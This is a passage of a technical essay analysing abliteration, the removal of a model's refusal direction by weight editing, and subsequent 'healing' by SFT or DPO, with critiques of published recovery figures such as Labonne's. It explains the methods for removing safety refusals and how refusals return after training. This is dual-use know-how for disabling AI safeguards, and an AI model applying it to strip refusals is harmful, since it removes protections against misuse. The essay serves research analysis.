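Other large GSM8K losses may also have several causes. In Young's 2025 comparison, the changes ranged from −18.81 to +1.51 points. The test used strict answer matching, which can reject a correct number in an unexpected format, while the 2026 study accepted more formats. If the edit also disrupted how Yi formats its answers, some of its almost 19-point loss would not be a loss of arithmetic ability. The published scores don't separate formatting failures from wrong answers.

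### Crude editing or the loss of refusal itself

The damage may come from imprecise editing or from removing refusal at all. If imprecision is the cause, a better edit would prevent much of the loss and leave little to heal. Otherwise, a better edit won't help much, and healing has to restore something that any removal of refusal would disturb.

A companion forum post compared a crude edit of Qwen3.5-27B with a careful one. The crude edit came from a developer who calls the method a proof of concept. The developer's script computes a direction from the difference between average activations at the last prompt token, in one fixed layer about 60% of the way through the model. It doesn't test whether that direction is a good choice.

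The careful version, which followed Arditi and colleagues, tested a candidate direction at every layer and at several token positions. The tests checked whether removing the direction stopped refusals, whether adding it caused them, and whether removing it left responses to harmless prompts largely unchanged.

The author expected crude editing to account for about three quarters of the TruthfulQA loss, but careful selection regained only about an eighth of it. The crude edit lowered the score from 58.36% to 51.34%, a loss of 7.02 points, and the careful edit lowered it to 52.20%, a loss of 6.16 points. The careful version refused no more often than the crude one, so the 0.86-point gain did not come from a weaker edit.

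Even the 0.86-point gap could be due to chance. A second scoring method counts a question as right only if the best true answer gets the highest probability. With that method, the gap was 0.73 points, less than half the standard error of a single score. So careful selection made no clear difference in this model.

The author infers that most of the loss is intrinsic to abliteration. But both edits estimate the refusal direction from a difference of averages, so they could share the same faults. Wollschläger and colleagues instead learned a direction by optimisation, which reduced the TruthfulQA loss by about 40%. At least part of the seemingly intrinsic loss may therefore come from the usual estimation method.

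### What projected and norm-preserving edits change

Two refinements change the edit itself instead of choosing among candidate directions. A projected edit first removes the refusal direction's component along the average activation on harmless prompts. Suppose that average is (4, 0) and the average on harmful prompts is (7, 4). The difference is (3, 4), which normalizes to r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). The standard edit changes the harmless average from (4, 0) to (2.56, −1.92).

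Projection drops the part of (3, 4) that lies along (4, 0), leaving (0, 4), or (0, 1) after scaling to length 1. Removing that direction leaves the harmless average at (4, 0) and moves the harmful average to (7, 0). The edit changes ordinary inputs less, but it removes only part of the original difference between the averages.

Each row of a matrix that writes to the residual stream produces one coordinate of the output. The standard edit changes the lengths of the rows and therefore the typical size of each coordinate, but later layers were trained on the original sizes. A norm-preserving edit scales every row back to its original length.

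However, rescaling the rows can bring back some of the removed direction. In the earlier example with r̂ = (0.6, 0.8), the edit turned the column (5, 5) into (0.8, −0.6). If that is the matrix's only column, restoring the row lengths turns it into (5, −5), whose component along r̂ is −1 instead of 0. In a real matrix, with thousands of columns, the edit changes the row lengths much less, so the effect is far smaller.

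Developers report that these refinements avoid much of the loss on GSM8K, but the published comparisons don't isolate their effect. In Young's 2025 comparison, two tools preserved Yi's arithmetic. One offers both refinements, though the paper doesn't specify whether Young used them, and the other doesn't rely on either.

Young's 2026 study compared plain edits with refined edits, which combined projection and norm preservation, in ten models. The plain edits changed GSM8K scores by −0.8 to +1.2 points and the refined ones by −2.0 to +0.8. Since neither kind caused much damage, there was little for the refinements to prevent. The refined edits had the modest advantage of removing more refusals in all ten models, with a similar effect on arithmetic.

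The norm-preserving edit of Gemma 4 12B lost 0.6 points on GSM8K, compared with 15.1 for the standard edit. But the two edits also changed different layers and used different directions, so the smaller loss may not be due to norm preservation.

### How both findings can hold

Careful selection barely reduces one loss, while a refined edit is reported to avoid much of another. These findings are compatible because they concern different changes to the procedure. Selecting the best candidate direction doesn't remove the harmless average from it or restore the lengths of the rows, so a developer can choose the direction carefully and still apply it in a way that disturbs ordinary inputs.

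TruthfulQA and GSM8K also test different abilities. On many TruthfulQA questions, a good answer rejects a popular belief or admits that nobody knows. A model that has become more willing to comply with requests may also be more willing to accept a false premise. GSM8K problems don't require that kind of restraint. There is no obvious reason for the edit to harm the model's arithmetic, except that it may disturb activations the reasoning happens to use, and a gentler edit can disturb them less.

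All ten edited versions of Gemma 4 12B lost ground on TruthfulQA, by 2.0 to 17.2 points, although six of them kept their GSM8K scores within 1.4 points of the original. The norm-preserving edit kept nearly all of its GSM8K score but lost 4.6 points on TruthfulQA. The standard edit lost 14.3 points on TruthfulQA, which suggests that crude editing can make the loss worse.

Results for Yi-1.5-9B suggest that a model can also lose accuracy on GSM8K without losing it on TruthfulQA. One edit lowered its GSM8K score by almost 19 points, while the forum author's careful edit had no significant effect on its TruthfulQA answers. These were different edits, so they don't prove that the two abilities are separate in Yi, but they make a single common cause less likely.

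Most plausibly, some TruthfulQA loss comes with the loss of refusal in many models, while most of the GSM8K loss is avoidable. If so, a better edit could replace much of the fine-tuning needed to recover GSM8K performance. Fine-tuning for TruthfulQA would have to teach the model to doubt false claims without teaching it to refuse requests again.

### Training that ties refusal to general ability

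How closely refusal is tied to other abilities depends partly on how a model learned to refuse. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected that ordinary refusals are easy to remove along one direction because they are short and formulaic. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, they trained three models on longer refusals, each with a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and an ethical explanation. The training set combined 4,289 of these refusals with 5,711 ordinary helpful answers.

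The researchers then abliterated the standard and retrained versions of each model. The retrained versions still refused more than 90% of harmful requests, while the standard ones refused 14% to 21%.

The table shows how the edit affected the models' other abilities. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so an increase is bad. Coherence is the share of responses that another language model judged consistent and well formed. Changes in MMLU and coherence are in percentage points.

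| Model | Refusals in training | MMLU | Perplexity | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | standard | −0.7 | +4.4 | 0 |
| Llama 2 7B | extended | −4.6 | +3.4 | −10.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | standard | −1.6 | +0.8 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | extended | −0.5 | +1.7 | −1.3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | standard | −1.3 | +0.6 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | extended | −5.2 | +22.8 | −3.8 |

Coherence fell in all three retrained models and in none of the standard ones. MMLU and perplexity were less consistent, each worsening by a larger amount in only two of the three retrained models. The clearest case is Qwen2.5 1.5B, whose perplexity nearly doubled, from 26.7 to 49.5.

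Abu Shairah and colleagues take this as a sign that refusal has become intertwined with general ability. They also tested the other candidate directions and found that the ones that removed more refusals tended to lower MMLU scores and raise perplexity more, as one would expect if the same directions served both refusal and general ability.

The researchers' method of choosing edits may exaggerate the effect. For each model, they chose the direction that removed the most refusals while keeping coherence above 70%. In the standard models, this removed most refusals with no measurable harm to coherence. No direction removed many refusals in the retrained models, so this method could select an edit that damaged coherence but removed only a few more refusals. A developer who cared more about capability would have chosen a less damaging edit.

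Losing the ability to refuse also can't explain the damage in the retrained models, because they could still refuse. The damage more likely occurred because the removed direction also carried information the models needed for ordinary writing. This supports the idea that refusal and capability can share directions, but it doesn't show that they overlap as much in models with ordinary safety training, which remained fully coherent after the edit.

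## How does further training change an edited model?

Training changes a model's weights in whatever way lowers a loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on the training examples. The standard losses for SFT and DPO include no term for the removed direction or, in normal use, for the original model. A healed model can therefore regain a lost score while the edit stays in its weights. In the closest experiment so far, edited models regained a lost behaviour this way.

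### What SFT rewards

SFT takes a prompt x and an example answer with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, write the loss for one example as

SFT loss = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

π is the model in training, and π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) is the probability it assigns to token yₜ given the prompt x and the earlier tokens of the example. The logarithm is natural, and Σₜ sums over all the tokens.

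Suppose the model gives the three tokens of a short answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. Their losses are 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30, so the last token accounts for more than 70% of the total. If that token is the end-of-answer marker, training on this example mostly teaches the model to stop.

During SFT, the model always continues text from the example rather than text it generated itself. A model stuck in a reasoning loop is continuing its own repetitions, which well-written examples don't contain. SFT may make loops less likely to start, but it doesn't train the model to get out of one.

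### What DPO rewards

DPO needs a prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. In the notation used here, the loss that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced is

DPO loss = −log σ(m), with m = β [log (π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − log (π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x))]

The reference model π₀ is a frozen model whose probabilities serve as a baseline. The margin m is positive if the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's is higher in the trained model than in the reference. The function σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ) converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The constant β sets how strongly training holds the model to the reference, and smaller values allow larger departures.

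In this example, the preferred answer to the earlier question about the tune of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" is that the composer is unknown, and the rejected answer contains an invented name. The table gives made-up log-probabilities for the two complete answers, with β = 0.1 and the edited model as the reference.

| Model | log π(y⁺) | log π(y⁻) | m | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited model, before training | −14 | −12 | 0 | 0.693 |
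| Healed model, outcome A | −12 | −17 | 0.7 | 0.403 |
| Healed model, outcome B | −16 | −21 | 0.7 | 0.403 |

Before training, the model and the reference are identical, so m is 0 and the loss is log 2. In outcome A, the preferred answer gains 2 and the rejected one loses 5, so m = 0.1 × (2 + 5) = 0.7. In outcome B, the preferred answer loses 2 and the rejected one loses 9, so m is again 0.1 × (−2 + 9) = 0.7.

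DPO does not distinguish these outcomes, even though in B the correct answer has become about seven times less likely (e² ≈ 7.4). The lost probability has gone to other answers that the loss does not include. Razin, Malladi and colleagues call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). When they trained Llama 3 8B on a single prompt to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, averaged over ten runs. Likelihood displacement tends to happen when the model represents the two answers similarly.

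Preferred answers that become less likely early in training don't usually recover. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) reports that 99.63% of the preferred answers that became less likely in the first pass through the data kept becoming less likely in each of the next three passes.

The loss can also fall without changing which answer the model gives the higher probability. In the example, the edited model gives the invented name a log-probability 2 units higher than the other answer. Training reverses this order only once m exceeds 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, and by then the loss has fallen to 0.598.

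*Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) reports that after DPO with β = 0.1, the margin favoured the better answer in 71.8% of test pairs for a Mistral model. But the model gave the better answer the higher probability in only 49.5% of pairs, up from 43.5% before training. Lowering β to 0.005 raised the second figure to 70.4%, but the model followed instructions less well than it did at β = 0.01.

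### Why the reference model matters

The reference model in DPO is normally a copy of the model before training starts. In healing, that is the edited model. *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration* mentions no separate reference model for its DPO run.

Rafailov and colleagues derive the DPO loss from a goal with two parts: give high probability to answers with a high reward r, and keep the KL divergence from the reference small. The best solution satisfies

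π(y⁺ | x) / π(y⁻ | x) = [π₀(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)] × exp((r⁺ − r⁻) / β)

where r⁺ and r⁻ are the rewards of the two answers. If the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the healed model keeps the reference's odds. Suppose the edit has changed a model's odds of a right answer over a wrong one from 4:1 to 1:1. If the preference data teach nothing about such answers, the ideal healed model still has odds of 1:1. The 4:1 appears nowhere in the calculation.

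This describes an ideal solution, and real training can drift from it, but an experiment on Llama 3.1 8B is consistent with it. In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied the internal directions associated with two behaviours, repeating text and flattering the user. They measured how much these directions overlapped with the base model's after training, where 1 means complete overlap. The average was 0.94 after DPO and 0.75 after SFT. Applying DPO after SFT did not return the directions to their original positions. Here SFT rather than a weight edit had moved the directions, but in both cases DPO starts from a changed model and uses it as the baseline.

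A developer could use the original model as the reference instead. Liu and colleagues tried stronger references on ordinary chat models. A better model from the same family raised their Mistral model's instruction-following score from 16.25 to 20.25, but the same reference left a Tulu 2 model at 7.85, below its score of 8.50 before any DPO. They suspect that a reference has to resemble the model in training. An original and its edited version are very similar, so compatibility is unlikely to be a problem. But the original also gives refusing higher odds than complying, so this reference would bring back refusals along with capability.

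DPO has no built-in pull towards the original model, but recovery is still possible. If the preferred answers in the training pairs resemble what the original would have written, DPO moves the edited model in that direction.

### What training can do to the removed direction

The edit replaces each matrix W with a matrix W′ that writes nothing along r̂, so r̂ᵀW′ = 0. If training adds an update ΔW, then

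r̂ᵀ(W′ + ΔW) = r̂ᵀΔW

Anything that the healed matrix writes along r̂ therefore comes from the update. Training has no weakened remnant to strengthen and has to learn this part afresh. (An edit with a strength α below 1 does leave a remnant, (1 − α)r̂ᵀW.)

The expression r̂ᵀΔW is a row of numbers, one for each input to the matrix, that measure how strongly each input pushes the output along r̂. This row must match the original row r̂ᵀW in both size and pattern to restore what the edit removed.

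For example, let r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and let W have the columns (5, 5) and (1, −3). The original row is then (7, −1.8), and the edit turns it into (0, 0). Suppose training learns the row (1.8, 7). This has the same length as the original row, but the cosine between them is 0, because 7 × 1.8 − 1.8 × 7 = 0. The layer writes along r̂ as strongly as before but in response to different inputs, so training has not restored any of the original row.

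### Why a low-rank adapter could undo the edit but has no reason to

The edit subtracts r̂(r̂ᵀW) from each matrix W that it changes. This product of one column and one row has rank one, and adding it back would reverse the edit exactly. A low-rank adapter adds ΔW = BA, where B has a few columns and A has equally many rows, so even a rank-one adapter could reverse the edit, with B = r̂ and A = r̂ᵀW. A rank-16 adapter could do the same and have 15 ranks left for other changes. Each edited matrix would need its own reversal, though, and an adapter that leaves the token-embedding matrix frozen can't reverse the edit there.

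Even when further training could reverse the edit, it will not necessarily do so. In plain gradient descent on the full matrix, one token changes W by −η g hᵀ, where h is the input to the matrix, g measures how the loss responds to each coordinate of the output, and η is the step size. The change along r̂ is −η (r̂ᵀg) hᵀ. It is large only if moving the output along r̂ would noticeably change the loss on that token, and its pattern follows the current input. The matrix's values from before the edit do not appear in this expression. An adapter's update has a different form, but it depends on the same g and h.

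Completely reversing the edit would also bring back the refusals. Healing has to recover whatever useful information the direction carried without restoring the signal to refuse. Training on harmless examples might favour the useful information, but only if writing along r̂ is an easy way to improve the answers.

### Working around the edit

Training could also restore the score while r̂ᵀΔW stays at zero. For example, a later layer may have used the component along r̂ to help choose between two steps in a calculation. If another direction in the residual stream carries similar information, that layer can learn to read that direction instead. Earlier layers can also learn to write the missing information along a new direction.

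Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, tested for this after removing the refusal direction from five chat models with 3 to 14 billion weights. They removed it completely in three models and varied the strength of the edit by layer in the other two. They then trained all the weights of each model with either SFT or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a separate reward model scores the model's answers.

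They measured the size of the update along r̂ relative to the original weights' component along r̂. They did the same for 1,000 random directions, because training changes the weights slightly along every direction. They also calculated the share of the edit that training had reversed. For a complete edit, this share is the relative size of the update along r̂ multiplied by the cosine between r̂ᵀΔW and r̂ᵀW.

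These measurements can separate three cases. If the update along r̂ is no larger than along random directions, training probably had little specific effect on r̂. If the update is larger and matches the original row, training has restored that row. If it is larger but has a different pattern, the model has learned to write something new along r̂. When the lost behaviour returns without the row being restored, the model probably produces that behaviour without relying on the original row.

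The table gives averages over the five models, which refused 90% of harmful requests before the edit and 6% after it.

| Further training | Refusal rate afterwards | Size of update along r̂ | Ratio to random directions | Share of edit reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 61% | 2.1% | 2.5 | 0.27% |
| RLHF | 7% | 0.7% | 4.1 | 0.04% |

SFT restored much of the refusal behaviour but left almost all of the edit in place. The update was larger along r̂ than along random directions, but mostly in a new pattern. In the runs with a complete edit, its average cosine with the original row was only 0.071. The ratio to random directions would be misleading by itself, because it was higher after RLHF, which restored hardly any refusals.

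This is strong evidence that behaviour can return without a reversal of the weights, but it doesn't show how. Inputs to a layer tend to concentrate in a few directions, so a small change in the weights can have a larger effect on the activations that occur in practice. Glass and colleagues did not measure how much of the component along r̂ had returned to the stream, and they did not remove r̂ again after training. If the refusals had survived a second removal, that would have shown directly that they no longer depended on r̂.

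The experiment also measured refusal rather than capability, and a healed arithmetic score might depend on r̂ more or less than the returning refusals did. The researchers expect low-rank adapters to leave the edit at least as intact as full training does, but they did not test any. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) gives some support, though it studied a different kind of edit, which inserts new facts into a model. Later training lowered the success of those edits by 38% on average when it changed all the weights and by 29% with low-rank adapters. These figures are based on the models' answers and don't show whether the weight changes survived.

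### What SFT and DPO can repair

SFT is the more direct way to repair the form of an answer. Every example shows where to put the result, how to set out the steps and when to stop, and the loss covers each of those tokens. DPO teaches these things only where the two answers in a pair differ, so a pair in which both are complete and well formatted provides little training signal about finishing or formatting.

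DPO can make a model less likely to end its answer. Liu and colleagues found that DPO lowered the probability of the end-of-answer marker more than that of any other common token. Their best Mistral model's answers averaged 359 tokens, up from 205 before training. Longer answers may be better, but this side effect is risky in an edited model that already fails to finish its reasoning. Training on pairs that mark a finished answer as better than one of the model's own loops would counter it, and would give DPO a signal that ordinary SFT examples lack.

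DPO is better suited than SFT to a model that still encodes the right answer but now assigns a higher probability to a wrong one, as the TruthfulQA results suggest for some edited models. DPO directly raises the probability of the right answer relative to the wrong one. SFT on true answers would also raise their probability, but without explicitly lowering that of false ones. It is uncertain how well either method would generalize to falsehoods that the training data don't cover.

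Reasoning is harder for DPO because a correct solution and an incorrect one may differ in only one line, and similar pairs are the most prone to likelihood displacement. Training can then lower the probability of the correct steps along with the mistake. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites four earlier studies in which DPO tended to make models worse at mathematics and reasoning. One remedy adds the SFT loss on the preferred answer to the DPO loss, so that outcome B in the worked example would have a higher loss than outcome A. Razin and colleagues got better results by removing the most similar pairs from the data, although they were training models to refuse, not to reason.

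Neither method is likely to bring back facts that the training data leave out. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) reports an example in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. Inserting new facts into its weights cut its retention of existing knowledge from 100% to about 80%, and later training on each of four unrelated tasks left it there. That training wasn't designed to repair the damage, but the result shows that more training doesn't restore lost knowledge by itself.

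### The risk of forgetting

Further training can also damage abilities that the edit left alone. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of SFT and DPO. It trained seven chat models with up to 80 billion weights on legal or medical data, then tested general abilities, including mathematics, coding, instruction following and style. Under matched training conditions, scores fell by an average of 12.7% relative to the starting model after SFT and 2.7% after DPO.

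SFT most harmed some of the abilities that healing is supposed to repair. After SFT, Llama models used 13.6% fewer reasoning steps, wrote answers that were 36% less verbose and scored 13.5% lower on instruction following. DPO after the SFT cut the instruction-following loss to 1.7%, so preference training can recover lost abilities even when it starts from the damaged model. But SFT caused this damage, partly by making answers shorter and more uniform, and preference training may not work the same way on damage from a weight edit.

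Evidence from model internals also favours gentler training methods. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compared SFT with reinforcement learning on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model learned the new task faster with SFT, but SFT disrupted more of its existing circuits. The study did not test DPO.

Joshi and colleagues dispute that SFT is inherently so destructive. They argue that earlier studies often chose training settings to maximise the gain on the new task, regardless of losses on other tasks. When they trained a Qwen model to use software tools, lowering the learning rate and batch size reduced its score on the new task by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 more points on existing abilities. In another case, a Llama model learned more than in the usual SFT run and forgot essentially nothing.

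Thede and colleagues used one fixed configuration across their models, so some of the 12.7% may be due to that configuration rather than to SFT itself. This weakens the argument for avoiding SFT in *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration*, at least if the training is gentle.

DPO can also reduce a model's capabilities. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a 4-billion-weight Qwen model with DPO, an added SFT term and low-rank adapters that changed only 0.034% of the weights. On three tasks involving company filings, the model's accuracy fell by 0.55 points at extracting details, 3.52 at writing structured commands and 30 at sorting requests into five categories.

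Most of the preferred answers in training were long pieces of analysis, while the sorting task required a single label and had no training pairs. That mismatch may explain the loss of sorting ability, though Yuan did not test it separately. More than 96% of the growth in the margin between preferred and rejected answers came from making rejected answers less likely, and the likelihood of preferred answers barely changed. Even a small adapter trained on sensible-looking preferences can ruin a skill that those preferences don't cover.

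Limiting the adapter to fewer directions reduces forgetting, but it also reduces how much the model learns. Thede and colleagues found that SFT with smaller adapters preserved more of the models' general abilities but taught them less about law. In healing, the same restriction would protect undamaged skills but limit how much training could repair the damaged ones.

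## How much did the published healing runs recover?

In the best-known healing run, a model's average score over four groups of benchmarks fell by 0.81 points after the edit and returned to its original value after further training, a recovery rate of 100%. But the loss was small enough to be chance, and the average leaves out GSM8K, on which the developer saw no improvement. In another run by the same developer, the recovery rate was about 808%, because the edit had barely lowered the score. Few developers since then have published scores for the original, edited and retrained models.

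### Two runs on the same preference data

Maxime Labonne, who proposed healing for abliterated models, did both runs in 2024. One started from Daredevil-8B, which combines the weights of nine fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B. Labonne describes it on its model card, *Daredevil-8B*, as a "mega-merge designed to maximize MMLU", and he abliterated it himself. The other started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, Meta's chat version, and used a copy that FailSpy had already abliterated and published.

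Labonne trained both edited models with DPO on the same general collection of about 40,000 preference pairs. He did not choose the pairs to target any particular damage. For Daredevil, he trained a low-rank adapter for one epoch instead of training the full weights.

He then scored the models on a four-part suite associated with Nous Research, a developer of open models. AGIEval takes questions from exams written for people, such as the American SAT and law-school admission tests. GPT4All is a group of common-sense and reading tests that includes HellaSwag. BigBench is a collection of varied reasoning tasks. The fourth part is TruthfulQA, described earlier.

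### The Daredevil run

The scores below are from Labonne's card for the healed model, *NeuralDaredevil-8B-abliterated*. The last column is the recovery rate that they imply.

| Test | Original | Edited | Healed | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGIEval | 44.13 | 43.29 | 43.73 | 52% |
| GPT4All | 73.52 | 73.33 | 73.60 | 142% |
| TruthfulQA | 59.05 | 57.47 | 59.36 | 120% |
| BigBench | 46.77 | 46.17 | 46.80 | 105% |
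| Average | 55.87 | 55.06 | 55.87 | 100% |

On AGIEval, for instance, the edit cost 0.84 points and training regained 0.44 of them, which is 52%.

Labonne writes on the model card that the training "successfully recovers the performance loss". This is correct for the average score, which returned to its original value because differences on individual tests cancelled out. The healed model scored 0.40 points below the original on AGIEval and a combined 0.42 points above it on the other three tests.

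TruthfulQA is one of the four tests, but it also accounts for about half of the points lost and nearly 60% of the points regained. The "100%" therefore comes mostly from a test of whether the model repeats popular myths, and it could mislead a reader who takes it as evidence about reasoning or knowledge in general.

The edit had done little harm to begin with. According to the card for *Daredevil-8B-abliterated*, the edited model still had the second-highest MMLU score of any 8-billion-parameter model on the public leaderboard in May 2024. It also scored 3.7 points higher than Llama 3 8B Instruct on the four-test average, a lead more than four times as large as its loss from the edit.

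Some of the loss may not be damage. Labonne built Daredevil to score as high as possible on MMLU, and part of a top-scoring model's lead is usually luck on those particular questions. Almost any change to its weights, even a harmless one, would then probably lower its score slightly. This applies most directly to MMLU and less to the four tests in the table.

### How uncertain the 100% is

Labonne's cards give no error bars, but it is possible to estimate them. Let O, E and H be the original, edited and healed scores and L = O − E the loss. The recovery rate is R = (H − E)/L. If each score has an independent standard error s, and s is small compared with L, the standard error of the rate is approximately

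SE(R) ≈ (s / L) × √(1 + R² + (R − 1)²)

Because the rate is calculated by dividing by the loss, L, halving L doubles the rate's uncertainty, even if the scores are just as precise.

TruthfulQA has a standard error of about 1.5 points. In this suite, AGIEval consists of eight fairly short exams, so its standard error is roughly 1 point. Even if the other two tests were perfectly precise, the average of the four would have a standard error of √(1.5² + 1²)/4, or about 0.45 points. With L = 0.81 and R = 1, the formula gives 0.45 × √2 / 0.81 = 0.79. The headline recovery rate of 100% therefore has a standard error of about 79 percentage points.

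This figure somewhat overstates the uncertainty, because the three models answered the same questions. It falls to about 56 points with the smaller error that Wang found for such paired comparisons. The usual 95% range would still run from slightly below zero to a little over 200%. Even with the smaller error, the loss itself is only 1.8 standard errors from zero, so it isn't certain that there was anything to recover.

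The result would be much more informative if the loss were large. In one of the 2025 edits described earlier, Yi-1.5-9B lost 18.81 points on GSM8K, where its score had a standard error of about 1.3 points. If further training restored the whole loss, the recovery rate would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points, which is small enough to tell a full repair from a half repair.

Of the four test scores, only TruthfulQA's fell by more than a point after the edit. Its 1.58-point drop would be unconvincing alone, but it is consistent with the drops other researchers have measured, so it is probably the most trustworthy loss in the table.

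### The arithmetic that the average hides

The Nous suite does not include GSM8K, but Labonne also submitted his models to Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that did. An automated account posted the original model's leaderboard scores in *Adding Evaluation Results*, and the healed model's are on Labonne's model card. ARC is a set of school science questions, and Winogrande tests whether a model can tell which noun a pronoun refers to.

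| Test | Original | Healed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 68.86 | 69.28 | +0.42 |
| HellaSwag | 84.50 | 85.05 | +0.55 |
| MMLU | 69.24 | 69.10 | −0.14 |
| TruthfulQA | 59.89 | 60.00 | +0.11 |
| Winogrande | 78.45 | 78.69 | +0.24 |
| GSM8K | 73.54 | 71.80 | −1.74 |
| Average | 72.41 | 72.32 | −0.09 |

The healed model's average is within a tenth of a point of the original's, but its GSM8K score is 1.74 points lower. That loss lowers the six-test average by only 0.29 points, and small gains on four other tests offset about three quarters of it.

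A large loss on one test is still likely to show in an average. Yi's 18.81-point loss would lower a six-test average by 3.1 points, and the other five tests would have to rise by almost 4 points each to offset it. The risk of missing a loss is greatest when it is moderate, as it is after most edits.

In *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration*, Labonne writes that the edit lowered performance on every benchmark and that training did not improve GSM8K. Taken literally, these statements mean the edited model scored below 73.54% but at least 71.80% on GSM8K, so the recovery rate is zero at best. The rate is 0% if the edited model scored 71.80%, and −100% if it scored 72.67%, halfway between the two limits, because training would then have lowered the score by as much as the edit had.

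Labonne suggested that the preference data contained too little mathematics. That is a reasonable guess, and it loosely fits the AGIEval result, because scores on AGIEval recovered least and some of its exams are mathematical. But others test reading and logic, so the overall score can't show that mathematics was responsible.

There are at least two other possible explanations. DPO tends to weaken mathematics, and if that caused the difference, adding more pairs of the same kind might not help. The difference between 73.54% and 71.80% may also be due to chance, since it amounts to 23 of the 1,319 GSM8K questions, or 1.4 standard errors. Labonne could have tested his own explanation by repeating the run with more mathematics in the data and comparing the GSM8K scores, preferably over several runs.

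Scores also depend on the test setup. The original Daredevil model scored 59.05 on TruthfulQA in the Nous suite and 59.89 on the leaderboard. This 0.84-point difference, for identical weights, is more than half the loss attributed to the edit. A recovery rate that takes its three scores from different setups could therefore be badly wrong even if each score is accurate.

### The Llama 3 8B Instruct run

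Labonne calls the other healed model, *Llama-3-8B-Instruct-abliterated-dpomix*, an experimental one. Its scores expose the weakness of the recovery rate more plainly.

| Test | Original | Edited | Healed | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGIEval | 41.22 | 40.23 | 41.60 | 138% |
| GPT4All | 69.86 | 69.50 | 69.95 | 125% |
| TruthfulQA | 51.65 | 52.44 | 54.22 | no loss |
| BigBench | 42.64 | 42.69 | 43.26 | no loss |
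| Average | 51.34 | 51.21 | 52.26 | 808% |

The edit barely changed the average, lowering it by 0.13 points, and the training then raised it by 1.05 points. Dividing the gain by the loss gives a recovery of about 808%, which is not a meaningful measure of repair because the loss was so small.

The recovery rate is very sensitive to small changes in the scores. Using unrounded averages of the four test scores gives 818% instead. If the edited model's average had been a tenth of a point lower, the rate would have been 500%, and if it had been a tenth of a point higher, the rate would have been more than 3,000%. The standard error of that average is several times larger than a tenth of a point.

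Recovery rates are meaningless for TruthfulQA and BigBench, because the edit slightly raised both scores and so left no loss to recover. The formula then divides by a negative number, giving −225% for TruthfulQA and −1,140% for BigBench, even though training improved the model on both tests.

The average loss is small because the combined drop of 1.35 points on AGIEval and GPT4All was partly offset by a combined rise of 0.84 on TruthfulQA and BigBench. *What abliteration actually costs and why KL won't tell you*, the forum post behind the truth-probe experiment, reports that a drop on TruthfulQA shows up "every time". Labonne's result was instead a rise of 0.79 points, but this is only about half a standard error, so the true effect of FailSpy's edit could easily have been a small drop.

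Labonne writes, without relying on the 808% figure, that the trained model outperformed Llama 3 8B Instruct and recovered the MMLU score lost to the edit. The first claim holds for all four tests in the table, with an average gain of 0.92 points over the original.

### Repair or general improvement

The two runs are more useful when compared, because they used the same training data on models that the edit had affected differently. If the training worked by repairing damage, it should have helped most where the edit had done the most harm.

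On TruthfulQA and BigBench, training raised both models' scores by similar amounts, although only Daredevil had lost points from the edit. On TruthfulQA, Daredevil lost 1.58 points and then gained 1.89, while Llama 3 8B Instruct lost none and gained 1.78. On BigBench, Daredevil lost 0.60 points and then gained 0.63, while Llama 3 8B Instruct lost none and gained 0.57.

The simplest explanation is that this preference data raises TruthfulQA and BigBench scores in models built on Llama 3 8B, abliterated or not. If so, the Daredevil recovery rates of 120% and 105% are weak evidence of repair, because the gain from training just happened to be close to the loss from the edit.

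The standard errors are large enough that the close agreement between the two runs must be partly luck. The AGIEval and GPT4All results are also consistent with real repair, since the edit lowered both scores in both models and training then raised them. Giving the unedited models the same training would have distinguished between the two explanations, but Labonne did not do this.

### No refusal rates after healing

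Labonne calls both healed models uncensored but reports no refusal rate for either. When he edited Daredevil, he judged the candidate directions by reading the model's answers to four harmful test prompts, which gives only a rough baseline for comparing refusals before and after healing.

The omission matters because further training can bring refusals back, as it did in the experiments by Glass and colleagues. The Nous tests are mostly multiple-choice and contain few requests that a model would refuse, so a model could recover its scores and start refusing again without any sign of it in the tables. The published figures show that the healed models scored about as well as the originals or slightly better, but not how much of the edit's intended effect was left.

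### A later comparison with error bars

Fine-tuning can raise a score above its level before abliteration, as happened with a larger and more recent model. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) is mainly about how further training can get past safeguards, but an appendix compares three versions of Llama 3.3 70B on 20 harmless chemistry tasks. The researchers had seen abliterated models improve after training on harmless data and wanted to know whether the training was only restoring what abliteration had removed.

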